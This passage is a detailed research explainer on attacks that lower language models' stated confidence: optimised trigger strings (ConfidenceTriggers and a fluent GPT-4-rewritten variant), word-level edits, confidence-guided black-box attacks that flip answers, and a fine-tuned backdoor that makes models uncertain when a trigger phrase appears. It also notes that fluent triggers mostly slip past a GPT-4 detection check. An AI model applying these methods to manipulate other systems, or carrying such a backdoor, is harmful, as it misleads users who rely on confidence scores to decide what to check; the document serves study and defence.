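The two versions also search different kinds of text. Crossover and mutation in the word-list version can put any two words next to each other. In the sentence version, GPT-4 tends to preserve meaning when it merges and rewords sentences, so the search probably stays close to the advice in the first 20 sentences and mostly changes its wording. This would make strange but effective strings harder to find.

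### Why the stated number gives no direct gradient

Someone who runs Llama-3-8B on their own machine can calculate gradients, but the stated confidence has no useful gradient because a very slight change to a trigger's embeddings usually leaves the stated number unchanged.

Suppose the model has written "B," and is about to write the number. It gives "80" a probability of 46% and "75" a probability of 44%. At temperature zero it writes the more probable one, so the stated confidence is 80%. A small change to the trigger shifts the probabilities to 45.5% and 44.5%, which is slightly better for the attacker, but the model still writes "80". A somewhat larger change makes "75" more probable than "80", and the stated confidence jumps from 80% to 75%. The gradient of the stated number is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

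Extracting the number from the reply by pattern matching adds another break, because there is no way to calculate a gradient through that operation.

The probabilities change smoothly, so a white-box search could use them, for example through a GCG loss on a target reply such as "B, 65%". It could also multiply each possible number by its probability and add up the results. If the model gives "90" a probability of 50%, "80" 30% and "60" 20%, the expected confidence is 81%. If a token swap changes the probabilities to 40%, 30% and 30%, the expected confidence falls to 78%, even though the model would still write "90". This measure could therefore show progress before the stated number changed.

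Both options are inferences from how these methods work. Obadinma and Zhu tested only black-box searches on stated confidence.

### How it compares with GCG

| | GCG | ConfidenceTriggers | ConfidenceTriggers-AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it optimises | Probability of a chosen opening sentence | Average stated confidence | Average stated confidence |
| Access to the target | Weights and gradients | Text replies | Text replies |
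| Source of new candidates | Gradient shortlist | Crossover and random words | Synonyms and GPT-4 |
| Cost of a run | 256,000 candidates tested | 36,000 to 64,800 calls | About 112,800 calls, plus GPT-4 |
| Typical result | Unreadable string of tokens | Unrelated words | Fluent sentences |

The table measures computation in different units for different methods. GCG can test a candidate on one request with a single forward pass, because the target sentence is fixed in advance. A call in ConfidenceTriggers makes the model write a reply token by token, so it can take far more computing time.

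ConfidenceTriggers and GCG differ more clearly in how many candidates they test. ConfidenceTriggers creates at most 16 new strings per generation, so a search of 20 generations tests at most 340 different strings, including the initial 20. It uses its calls to measure each string over many questions. GCG tests hundreds of candidates at every step, after using the gradient to rule out most of the poor ones.

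When Zou and colleagues built one suffix for many requests, they started with a single request and added the next only once the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. Obadinma and Zhu instead drew on the whole training set from the start when choosing questions to test each candidate trigger. This suits their aim of lowering average confidence, which can fall even if the trigger does nothing on some questions. For the same reason, a low average doesn't guarantee an effect on any particular question.

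ConfidenceTriggers gets much less information from each test than GCG does. A backward pass in GCG estimates the effect of every possible token at every position, while a batch of 48 answers in ConfidenceTriggers gives one noisy number for a whole string, with no indication of which of the 20 words lowered the confidence. A gradient search might therefore find stronger triggers on an open model, but Obadinma and Zhu did not compare the two methods on stated confidence.

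### Confidence as a guide to wrong answers

In ConfidenceTriggers, the attacker tries to lower the stated confidence, and the score doesn't depend on the answer. A string that moves the model from "B, 80%" to "B, 60%" scores the same as one that moves it to "C, 60%".

Other attacks use the model's stated confidence as feedback in pursuit of a different goal, usually a wrong answer. An attacker who sees only the answer learns nothing from an edit that leaves it unchanged. But if the stated confidence drops from 90% to 70%, the edit may have brought the model closer to changing its answer, and the attacker can build on it. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* reports that stated confidence can guide several kinds of black-box attack.

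In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) tested this idea on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They used three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), sorting news stories by topic (AG-News), and answering yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA).

The researchers first asked the model for 6 to 20 guesses, depending on the task, and then for its confidence in each guess on a five-level scale from "lowest" to "highest". They combined these into one number per answer using a formula based on the Dirichlet distribution, a standard tool for estimating probabilities from counts. Roughly, a guess marked "highest" adds five points to its answer and one marked "lowest" adds one. Suppose the model guesses "yes" four times with high confidence, worth four points each, and "no" twice with low confidence, worth two each. "Yes" then has 16 of the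 20 points, or 80%, ignoring some small constants in the formula.

The attack chooses up to five words in the text and tries synonyms for each. It keeps a synonym if the model's confidence in its current answer falls, and stops when the answer becomes wrong. A similarity check rejects edits that change the meaning of the text too much.

The attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. By this measure, Formento and colleagues' attack did better than earlier word-swapping attacks that used only the model's answer, in all six combinations of model and task. Its successful attempts also took fewer queries, averaging 26 for film reviews on Llama-3-8B, compared with 83 for SSPAttack, an earlier method that makes many edits at once and then undoes as many as it can. The saving disappears when failed attempts are included, with film-review averages of 22 queries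 for the new attack and 11 for SSPAttack.

These results don't isolate the value of the feedback, because the attacks also search in different ways. SSPAttack starts with a heavily edited text, while the attack by Formento and colleagues starts with the original and adds one edit at a time.

Results across tasks only partly support Formento and colleagues' argument that the attack works because stated confidence is reasonably well calibrated. On Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded most often on StrategyQA, where calibration error was lowest. But confidence was also worst there at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.66 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.97 for film reviews, where the attack succeeded least often. Question difficulty may matter more. The model got only about 60% of the StrategyQA questions right before the attack, so many of its correct answers may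 have been close to guesses and easy to overturn.

*Exploiting Prompt-induced Confidence for Black-Box Attacks on LLMs* (Chen, Tang and Chen, 2025) built on this work with the Prompt-Guided Ensemble Attack. The researchers had found that the wording of a prompt can change the stated confidence even when the answer stays the same, so they added three prompt prefixes that tell the model to think carefully before it answers. They also added a second kind of edit, called word-merge, in which a language model fills in a masked part of the text. The attack tries both kinds of edit and selects those that lower confidence.

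The table gives attack success rates. The first column of results shows the best of the earlier attacks that saw only the answer.

| Model and task | Best earlier attack | Formento and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 9.7% | 19.7% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, AG-News | 26.7% | 30.7% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, StrategyQA | 29.7% | 45.7% | 77.0% |
| Mistral-7B, SST-2 | 16.1% | 17.9% | 30.2% |
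| Mistral-7B, AG-News | 26.4% | 38.3% | 54.2% |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 31.0% | 39.3% | 75.7% |

The largest gains are on StrategyQA, where accuracy fell to about 14% on both models. Guessing would give about 50% on these yes-or-no questions, so the attack reliably steered the models to the wrong answer rather than just confusing them.

It is less clear which of the two additions produced the gain. The prefixes did not always improve calibration. One cut Llama-3-8B's calibration error on film reviews from 12.6 to 7.3 points but raised Mistral-7B's on StrategyQA from 13 to 18. The attack still worked very well on Mistral-7B, so the wider choice of edits may account for much of the gain.

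Chen and colleagues also ran the attack on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. On StrategyQA it succeeded in only 12.4% of cases on Gemma and 23.2% on Qwen. On film reviews it succeeded in 42.5% and 37.5%, slightly better than on the first two models. An attack guided by stated confidence can evidently be strong on one model and weak on another of similar size, even on the same questions.

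## How much did optimised triggers lower confidence?

On Llama-3-8B, optimised triggers lowered stated confidence by an average of 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for random words about uncertainty. On GPT-3.5-turbo, the same kind of search lowered it by only 1.6 points, while the fluent version, ConfidenceTriggers-AutoDAN, lowered it by 6.7. The Llama average comes mostly from a few very large drops, some of which are questionable.

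### The test and its results

Obadinma and Zhu tested the triggers on about 200 new questions from each of TruthfulQA, MedMCQA and StrategyQA. They used four elicitation methods on each dataset, which makes twelve conditions per model.

Any string of odd words might affect a model's stated confidence, so the researchers repeated the test with a control string of 20 randomly chosen words related to confidence. The control has the same length and theme as the strings the search starts from, but it has not been optimised.

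The table shows how many points the average stated confidence fell. A minus sign means that it rose.

| Dataset and method | Llama: random words | Llama: Confidence-Triggers | Llama: AutoDAN version | GPT-3.5: random words | GPT-3.5: Confidence-Triggers | GPT-3.5: AutoDAN version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Base | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 9.0 |
| TruthfulQA, chain-of-thought | 1.3 | 29.5 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
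| TruthfulQA, multi-step | 2.1 | 24.9 | 7.9 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 12.5 |
| TruthfulQA, self-consistency | 1.1 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| MedMCQA, Base | 0.6 | 8.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 8.6 |
| MedMCQA, chain-of-thought | −1.4 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| MedMCQA, multi-step | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| MedMCQA, self-consistency | −1.4 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| StrategyQA, Base | −6.3 | 3.1 | 13.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 6.1 |
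| StrategyQA, chain-of-thought | 3.1 | 24.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| StrategyQA, multi-step | 1.9 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 16.7 |
| StrategyQA, self-consistency | −0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| **Average** | 0.3 | 10.3 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 6.7 |

On Llama-3-8B, the original triggers lowered confidence more than random words did in all twelve conditions, so the search clearly worked better than random choice. On GPT-3.5-turbo, they did so in only eight of twelve. Twelve coin tosses would give eight or more heads about one time in five, so there is little evidence that the original search worked on this model.

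The fluent version shows the reverse pattern. On GPT-3.5-turbo it lowered confidence more than the original triggers in every condition, and its effect was fairly even across them, with a median drop of 6.5 points. On Llama-3-8B it did worse than the original in nine of twelve conditions, and a third of its total effect came from StrategyQA with the Base prompt. That condition was also unusual in the study's other tests. Llama-3-8B's average confidence there was 43% before any attack, below the 50% that a random guess would justify on a yes-or-no question, and random words raised it by 6.3 points.

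The search picks the best of hundreds of strings, whereas the control appears to be a single random string for each test. A stricter control would have used the best of several hundred random strings, with no crossover or mutation. That might already have produced a noticeable drop in confidence, so without this comparison we can't tell how much crossover and mutation contributed.

### Three results make up most of the Llama average

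Three of the twelve Llama conditions account for 64% of the total drop: TruthfulQA with the chain-of-thought prompt (29.5 points), TruthfulQA with the multi-step prompt (24.9), and StrategyQA with the chain-of-thought prompt (24.7). The other nine average 4.9 points, and the median of all twelve is 5.4. About 5 points is therefore a better estimate of a trigger's typical effect on Llama-3-8B than the mean of about 10.

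The 29.5-point figure is an average over all the questions. Stated confidence changed on 66% of them, by an average of 44.7 points, and stayed the same on the rest.

The self-consistency results make the large drops harder to interpret. On TruthfulQA, confidence fell by 29.5 points with chain-of-thought but by 4.5 with self-consistency, which averages the scores of three chain-of-thought replies. On StrategyQA, the drops were 24.7 and 0.2 points. Averaging makes a score steadier without pushing it up or down, so the two methods should have shown about the same drop.

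The triggers may work mainly at temperature zero, where a small change can alter the whole reply. Chain-of-thought used this setting, but self-consistency did not. If the triggers do depend on it, they would matter much less in the many services that sample at a higher temperature.

Replies with no confidence figure could also have caused the drop. The program scores such a reply as a blind guess, which is 25% on these TruthfulQA questions. Llama-3-8B normally averaged about 87% with chain-of-thought, so each missing figure would count as a drop of about 62 points. If 48% of replies had lost their figure, that would explain the entire 29.5-point drop. This could happen without the model becoming less confident. The figure comes at the end of the reply, so a trigger that only made the model reason at greater length could push it past the 400-token limit.

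Obadinma and Zhu call such cases rare but give no separate count for prompts with triggers. The small drops with self-consistency are also evidence against this explanation, unless the program left out missing numbers when it averaged the three replies.

The accuracy figures are another reason for caution. The published percentages of flipped answers imply that, before the trigger was added, Llama-3-8B got only 11 of 200 TruthfulQA questions right with chain-of-thought. Guessing would get about 50, and the same model got 87 right with the Base prompt. With the multi-step prompt, it got 20 right in this test but 91 in the study's word-level tests. Asking a model to explain its reasoning would not lower its accuracy that much, so it is more likely that the program misread or mismarked many of the replies. The program extracts the confidence scores from the same replies, so the measurements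 behind two of the three largest drops may be unreliable.

### What any added text does

Random words changed the stated confidence almost as often as optimised triggers did. On Llama-3-8B, the score changed on 57.7% of answers with random words and 66.2% with triggers. The rises and falls from random words nearly cancelled out, while triggers lowered the changed scores by 17.2 points on average. The search therefore seems to have mainly steered the changes downwards, rather than making the model much more sensitive.

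Answer flips should be compared in the same way. The table gives the average percentage of answers that changed, with separate figures for answers that were right before the attack and those that were wrong.

| | Llama: right answers | Llama: wrong answers | GPT-3.5: right answers | GPT-3.5: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 45.2% | 62.0% | 5.9% | 20.6% |
| ConfidenceTriggers | 55.9% | 62.4% | 6.9% | 26.2% |
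| ConfidenceTriggers-AutoDAN | 7.2% | 22.3% | 6.5% | 25.9% |

Optimised triggers changed 55.9% of Llama-3-8B's correct answers, but random words changed 45.2%, so optimisation accounts for at most 10.7 percentage points. For answers that were wrong to start with, optimised triggers had almost no more effect than random words. Fluent triggers changed far fewer answers than random words did, presumably because ordinary sentences disturb the model less than a jumble does.

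Confidence fell most on TruthfulQA with chain-of-thought, but the optimised trigger changed slightly fewer answers there than random words did (139 of 200, compared with 144). The trigger changed all 11 of the answers that were originally correct, while random words changed nine. This result is one source of the study's statement that attacks changed up to 100% of correct answers.

Some flips would happen even with no added text, because self-consistency samples its replies and can produce different answers to the same question. The raw percentages include these flips, which the comparison with random words accounts for.

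Stated confidence also appears sensitive to how the system prompt is phrased. As a possible defence, Obadinma and Zhu had GPT-3.5 rephrase the system prompt to try to break up any trigger. When the prompt was clean, rephrasing lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's stated confidence by an average of 10.1 points across the nine conditions they tested, which left out self-consistency. In the same conditions, the fluent triggers lowered it by 7.7 points and the original triggers by 1.8.

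A rewording that wasn't designed to affect confidence lowered it more than the best optimised attack did. The rewording may have lost some of the instructions about format or about what the percentage means, which would mean it changed the prompt's meaning as well as its wording. But developers often rewrite system prompts, and could lower the scores this much without any attacker. On Llama-3-8B, the average effect of rephrasing was close to zero, though individual conditions ranged from a rise of 24.8 points to a fall of 7.9.

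### Editing words instead of adding them

The study's other attacks change words that are already in the prompt. Obadinma and Zhu tested four of them:

- VCA-TF, based on an earlier attack called TextFooler, deletes each word in turn to find out which ones affect stated confidence most. Starting with the most important word, it tries synonyms and keeps the one that lowers confidence furthest.
- VCA-TB, based on TextBugger, ranks words in the same way but also makes small spelling changes, such as swapping two letters or inserting a space.
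- SubSwapRemove goes through the text and either replaces a word with a synonym, swaps it with its neighbour or deletes it.
- Typos makes random typing errors, with up to 25 rounds of changes.

Each attack keeps only edits that lower the model's stated confidence. A separate program compares the edited text with the original and rejects edits that change the meaning too much. The attack stops if the model's answer changes.

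Editing the question with SubSwapRemove lowered confidence by an average of 10.2 points on Llama-3-8B and 5.0 on GPT-3.5-turbo. The Llama average is almost the same as that of the optimised triggers, but it does not depend on a few extreme results, and the median of 11 points is about twice the median for triggers. Typos produced the largest single drop from editing questions, about 30 points, on GPT-3.5-turbo with StrategyQA and the multi-step prompt.

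The two kinds of attack are tested differently, however. A trigger has to work on questions that the search never used, while a word-level attack makes new edits for each question and is scored on that same question, so it should do better. With self-consistency, a word-level attack can also keep an edit that only happened to coincide with a low random score. Matching these tailored edits on average, even unevenly, is therefore a good result for one fixed string.

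Word-level edits to the system prompt lowered confidence even more. With the Base and chain-of-thought prompts, SubSwapRemove lowered it by an average of 11.2 points across the two models, compared with 6.9 for the original triggers in the same conditions. On Llama-3-8B with StrategyQA and chain-of-thought, average confidence fell from 92.4% to 51.8%, a larger drop than any trigger caused. But the attack rewrote the system prompt separately for each question, and someone who tampers with a system prompt once cannot know which questions will follow. The result is therefore better evidence of the model's sensitivity than of a practical attack.

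Confidence was easiest to lower with the multi-step prompt. SubSwapRemove lowered the multi-step score by at least 10 points on every dataset and both models, while GPT-3.5-turbo's score with the Base prompt never fell by more than about 1 point. The multi-step score combines several stated numbers, and an edit can affect any of them.

Other tests show that these drops depend on targeting confidence. Obadinma and Zhu tested models on film reviews that other researchers had altered to make models misjudge them. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell by about 14 points, but average confidence fell by no more than 5 points on either model. They also removed words from the questions in order of importance. Average confidence stayed high, within 15 points of its original level, even when most of a question was gone.

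Even when SubSwapRemove had to leave the answer unchanged, confidence fell by 9.2 points on Llama-3-8B and 5.0 on GPT-3.5-turbo. Asking the model for a phrase such as "very certain" instead of a percentage gave no real protection, and neither did asking for its confidence in a separate step after the answer.

### Simply asking for a low score

Obadinma and Zhu also tried twelve plain phrases about confidence, apparently on TruthfulQA. The most direct alternative to a trigger was a polite request for a low confidence score, placed in the system prompt. For each model, the table compares this request with the better of the two kinds of trigger on the same dataset.

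| Elicitation method | Llama: ConfidenceTriggers | Llama: plain request | GPT-3.5: AutoDAN version | GPT-3.5: plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.6 | 49.9 | 9.0 | 29.0 |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.5 | 15.3 | 4.4 | 21.0 |
| Multi-step | 24.9 | 11.2 | 12.5 | 19.0 |
| Self-consistency | 4.5 | 14.4 | 6.8 | 14.8 |
| **Average** | 15.6 | 22.7 | 8.2 | 21.0 |

The request lowered confidence more than the trigger in six of the eight comparisons and had the larger average effect on both models. The trigger lowered it more only on Llama-3-8B with the chain-of-thought and multi-step prompts, the two conditions with the implausibly low accuracy. The evidence that an optimised string can lower confidence more than a request therefore comes from the study's least trustworthy figures.

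Other plain phrases worked less well. Telling GPT-3.5-turbo to be underconfident lowered its score by an average of 7.9 points. The fluent trigger lowered it by 8.2, so 100 generations of search gained little over a plain instruction. Adding a statement of 0% confidence to the system prompt had almost no effect on the model's score. The model evidently responds much more to an instruction about the score than to a remark about confidence.

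The plain phrases also show that the answer flips on Llama-3-8B have little to do with lowering confidence. With chain-of-thought, the request for a low score and a request for a high score each flipped nine of the 11 correct answers, as random words had.

### What is left for optimisation to add

Obadinma and Zhu acknowledge that simply asking a model to lower its stated confidence works. They are concerned with changes that users do not notice, whether made by a third party or caused by the user's own typing errors.

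This is a good reason to study hidden changes, especially word-level attacks. A misspelled word in a database record looks like an ordinary mistake, while a request for low confidence there would look very strange. The argument is weaker for triggers, which are worth using only if they are harder to detect than a request in the same system prompt.

Obadinma and Zhu asked GPT-4 to check GPT-3.5-turbo's prompts for gibberish or attempts to lower confidence. Depending on the condition, GPT-4 flagged between 0% and 24% of the prompts in which the fluent trigger had lowered confidence. It also flagged up to 19% of clean prompts. The fluent trigger can get past this kind of check, but they did not test the plain request the same way, so GPT-4 might have missed that too.

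An optimised trigger might also work on a model trained to ignore plain requests about its confidence score. Neither Llama-3-8B nor GPT-3.5-turbo resisted such requests strongly enough to test this.

### Larger and newer models

Because of the cost, Obadinma and Zhu ran only two attacks on larger models, SubSwapRemove and VCA-TB, and applied both to questions. SubSwapRemove lowered average confidence by 4.7 points on Llama-3-70B, less than half the drop on Llama-3-8B. It lowered confidence by about 6 points on GPT-4o, slightly more than on GPT-3.5-turbo. VCA-TB lowered confidence by 4.2 and 4.8 points on the two larger models. So larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to influence.

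SubSwapRemove still flipped about a quarter of the correct answers on each of the larger models, compared with an average of 42% on the two smaller ones. The multi-step prompt was again the weakest. On StrategyQA, GPT-4o's average confidence fell from 80.1% to 64.9%.

These results don't show whether an optimised trigger would work on either model. A word-level attack can adapt to each question, while a trigger has to exploit a weakness that many questions share, and a model can be vulnerable to one but nearly immune to the other, as GPT-3.5-turbo was. Both larger models also date from 2024.

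As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the trigger experiments on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest related studies, by Formento et al. and Chen et al., also tested models from 2024 or earlier.

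## Does the model become less certain, or only say so?

Nobody appears to have measured whether a trigger makes a model less certain of its answer. Obadinma and Zhu recorded only the answers and stated confidence in their trigger experiments, but they also tracked token-probability confidence in their word-level attacks on Llama-3-8B. On one dataset, those attacks roughly halved stated confidence, while token-probability confidence rose slightly. Other researchers have found that the two measures are only loosely related even without an attack.

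### Three explanations for a lower number

Suppose a trigger changes the reply to the insulin question from "B, 80%" to "B, 65%". The model may be less sure of its answer because the extra words interfere with how it processes the question and make the wrong options more plausible. Or the trigger's words about doubt may have primed the model to state a lower percentage, since a language model predicts text that fits what came before. Or the model may treat the trigger as an instruction from the developer to state low confidence, and follow it.

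These effects could also act together. The original triggers consist of words about uncertainty, which could both prime the model and be taken as a hint. For the fluent version, the most natural explanation is that the model is following an instruction.

The random control words had very little effect, which is evidence against simple priming. But priming could still explain the result, because a random draw may mix words that suggest doubt with words that suggest certainty, while the search can select the ones that lower the confidence score.

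A number in the prompt has a much stronger effect. Obadinma and Zhu added a first-person statement of confidence that included a percentage to the user's question. With the Base prompt, the models' average stated confidence was often very close to that percentage.

| Percentage in the added statement | Llama-3-8B | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 69% |
| 25% | 33% | 32% |
| 50% | 52% | 53% |
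| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 98% | 100% |

Two such different models are unlikely to have reached the same levels of real certainty, so they were probably copying the number. This could be priming, or the models could have treated the statement as a request. The effect was weaker when the statement was in the system prompt, where the triggers go. With a statement of 50% confidence there, Llama-3-8B reported 73% and GPT-3.5-turbo reported 91%.

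A cleaner test would repeat the trigger search with 2,000 neutral words, such as the names of fruit, furniture and tools. Wallace and colleagues similarly barred opinion words from their search. If triggers such as "walnut kettle ribbon" lowered stated confidence as much as the original ones, neither priming by words about doubt nor instruction-following would explain the drop well. The researchers could then check the token probabilities. If these fell too, the model would probably be less sure of its answer. If they did not, the trigger might work through some quirk in how the model picks a number, which none of the three explanations covers.

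If the neutral search failed, priming and instruction-following would both remain possible explanations. To tell them apart, researchers could put words about doubt into text that is clearly not addressed to the model, such as a quoted weather forecast. Priming should still work there, but an instruction should lose most of its effect.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities under attack

Obadinma and Zhu compared the two kinds of confidence on Llama-3-8B with the Base prompt. For this comparison they edited the words of the questions and used no triggers. The table averages the results of the four word-level attacks.

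| Dataset | Verbal confidence before | Change in points | Token-probability confidence before | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 87.6% | −3.1 | 85.5% | −3.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 87.1% | −3.7 | 94.0% | −0.8 |
| StrategyQA | 43.2% | −19.8 | 92.3% | +1.5 |

On MedMCQA, verbal confidence and token-probability confidence fell by about the same amount, as they would if the model had become less sure. On TruthfulQA, most of the drop was in verbal confidence. On StrategyQA, the four attacks lowered verbal confidence from about 43% to between 20% and 27%, while token-probability confidence stayed above 92% and rose slightly every time, although Obadinma and Zhu write that both measures fell after the attacks.

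On StrategyQA, the attacks changed many of the model's answers as well as lowering its stated confidence. Random typing errors flipped 72% of the right answers and 79% of the wrong ones. Token-probability confidence refers to whichever answer is most probable after the attack. A high figure therefore doesn't show that the model stayed just as certain and only stated lower numbers, because it may be confidence in the opposite answer.

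The stated confidence on StrategyQA is also strange, because it starts below the 50% of a blind guess. Missing numbers can't explain this, since the program records them as 50%. The drop came from between a quarter and just over a third of the questions, where confidence fell by 60 to 70 points on average. Swings that large would make sense if the model sometimes gave the chance that the statement was true, rather than the chance that its answer was right. "True, 90%" would then become "false, 10%", with the model equally sure both times. Obadinma and Zhu did not test this, but it could account for much of the gap between the two measures.

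They also calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if both measures put the questions in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Before the attacks, eight of the twelve correlations were within 0.1 of zero, and the others ranged from −0.52 to 0.31. After the attacks, the correlation fell in seven of the twelve comparisons and rose in the other five. Obadinma and Zhu conclude that the attacks made the two measures even less aligned, but a seven-to-five split could easily be chance.

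The pre-attack correlation for a dataset should be the same for every attack, because the model answered the same questions at temperature zero. But on MedMCQA it ranges from −0.15 to 0.31. Perhaps each figure covers only the questions on which that attack worked. Until someone explains the difference, the averages in the table are better evidence than the correlations.

A weak link between the two measures is still likely, because a much larger study, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), found one when comparing them in 30 models on eight classification tasks. The link was weak on average for individual questions, though stronger on easier ones. Cues about attitude in the prompt raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the token probabilities. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language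 Models* (2026) points out that most benchmarks nevertheless elicit stated confidence with a single prompt wording, which assumes that the wording doesn't matter.

### Deleting most of the question

In Obadinma and Zhu's word-deletion test, average stated confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level. It moved up and down rather than falling steadily, while the answers changed more often as more words were deleted. If stated confidence depended mainly on how well the model could work out the answer, it should have fallen sharply as the question disappeared.

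The answer options may have remained intact, since the study's attacks on questions didn't change them. A model can sometimes pick a sensible option without the full question. But this can't explain the result on StrategyQA, where the only options are true and false.

Habit is a more likely reason. The models rarely stated low confidence, whatever the input, and most often stated 95%. Obadinma and Zhu looked for a source of this habit in ordinary text. Percentages in a set of reading-comprehension passages were spread much more widely, and 95% was uncommon. In Reddit conversations, however, the percentages people gave for how sure they were skewed high, much like the models' scores. The models may have picked up the way people exaggerate their certainty in conversation.

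*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports the same pattern in other small models. Instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for a bare percentage, gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Measures based on token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better. The paper calls this a readout failure, meaning that the model has useful information about its own accuracy that the stated number doesn't reflect.

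A few well-chosen edits to StrategyQA questions lowered average confidence more than deleting most of the question did. This suggests that the attacks work mainly by finding wordings that change the model's stated confidence, rather than by making the question harder to answer. The evidence isn't conclusive, because large rises and falls on individual questions can cancel out in an average.

Obadinma and Zhu also hid or randomised the confidence figures for half the steps in the model's own multi-step replies, then had the model produce its final figure again. Randomising the figures lowered final confidence by an average of 10 to 20 points at most, and hiding them lowered it by 30 to 40 points in the most extreme cases. The final figure evidently depends only loosely on the earlier ones.

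### Better calibration, worse ranking

An attack can reduce an overconfident model's expected calibration error (the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy) while also making the model less likely to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

Suppose a model gives 200 answers, in two groups of 100, and 80 are right in group A and 60 in group B. The model states 95% confidence for group A and 85% for group B, so the gaps are 15 and 25 points, and the error is their average, 20 points. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 50% means the scores separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

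| | Confidence in group A | Confidence in group B | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 95% | 85% | 20 points | 62% |
| Every score falls by 20 points | 75% | 65% | 5 points | 62% |
| Group A falls by 30, group B by 10 | 65% | 75% | 15 points | 38% |
| Every score becomes 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 50% |

All three attacks reduce the calibration error because the model was already overconfident. The last one makes calibration perfect, but the scores no longer help anyone decide which answers to check. After the uneven drop, a reviewer who started with the low scores would check the better answers first.

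Obadinma and Zhu measured calibration error on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B under two word-level attacks, SubSwapRemove and VCA-TB. The error rose in 16 of 24 conditions on GPT-4o, where the average went from 19.0 to 20.5 points, and in 10 of 24 on Llama-3-70B, where the average stayed at 23.0. Some of the Llama-3-70B results for TruthfulQA and StrategyQA appear to have swapped labels, because the errors before the attack match across the two datasets instead of within each one, but this doesn't affect the totals.

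Whether the error rose or fell depended more on the dataset than on the model. On MedMCQA it rose in 14 of 16 conditions, while on StrategyQA it fell in six of eight for GPT-4o. Changed answers probably explain much of this difference. On a true-or-false question, changing a wrong answer makes it right, which partly offsets the right answers that the attack turns wrong. On a question with four options, a changed wrong answer is often still wrong, so accuracy falls along with confidence, and the model can end up more overconfident than before.

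Obadinma and Zhu argue that attacks can disturb the ranking of answers even if calibration improves. This is the more important risk for anyone who uses confidence scores to choose which answers to review, but they report calibration error and no measure of ranking. For triggers, they do not report calibration error either.

### Attacks on the token probabilities

Researchers attacked models' computed confidence before anyone attacked their stated confidence. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes how to disrupt a neural network's uncertainty estimates without reducing its accuracy. *Calibration Attacks* (2024), an earlier paper by Obadinma and Zhu with Hongyu Guo, describes four kinds of attack that change a model's confidence but not its predicted label. They lower confidence, raise it, randomise it, or try to make calibration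 as bad as possible.

An attack that leaves the model's answer unchanged can't push that answer's probability below 25% on a four-option question, since the most probable option always has at least that probability. Verbal confidence has no such limit, because a model can write "B, 10%" and still choose B.

In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) came close to this limit with a backdoor. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama-3-8B, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a trigger phrase. One part of the training loss rewarded the model for spreading its probability evenly over the options when the trigger was present, and the other part rewarded it for keeping its original answer.

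The first part used KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If four options have probabilities of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, the divergence from an even split is 0.90. If the probabilities are 28%, 24%, 24% and 24%, it is only 0.002, although the first option is still the most probable. Training can therefore remove almost all the model's certainty without changing its answer.

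The backdoor raised uncertainty on every test question for three of the models and on 97.2% for the fourth, Yi-34B. Zeng and colleagues counted any rise as a success, so these rates measure how often uncertainty rose, not by how much. The backdoor also worked with a chain-of-thought prompt that the models had not seen in training, on every question for three models and on 76.8% for Mistral-7B. On medical questions, Mistral-7B's rate was 57.2%.

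They also used Mistral-7B to test defences. Further training on 2,000 clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100%, and deleting improbable words left it at 98%. Removing the 20% of the model's weights closest to zero lowered it to 76.8%.

In this attack the model does become less certain, at least as measured by its token probabilities, because the training changes those probabilities directly. Zeng and colleagues did not ask the models to state a percentage, so a backdoored model might still write "B, 80%" when its probabilities are almost evenly split. An optimised trigger may do the reverse, lowering the stated percentage while the probabilities still strongly favour one answer.

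### What the stated number reflects inside the model

Confidence measured from token probabilities may not be the right standard for judging whether a model is actually less certain. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B produces its stated confidence and found that it depends on more than token probabilities.

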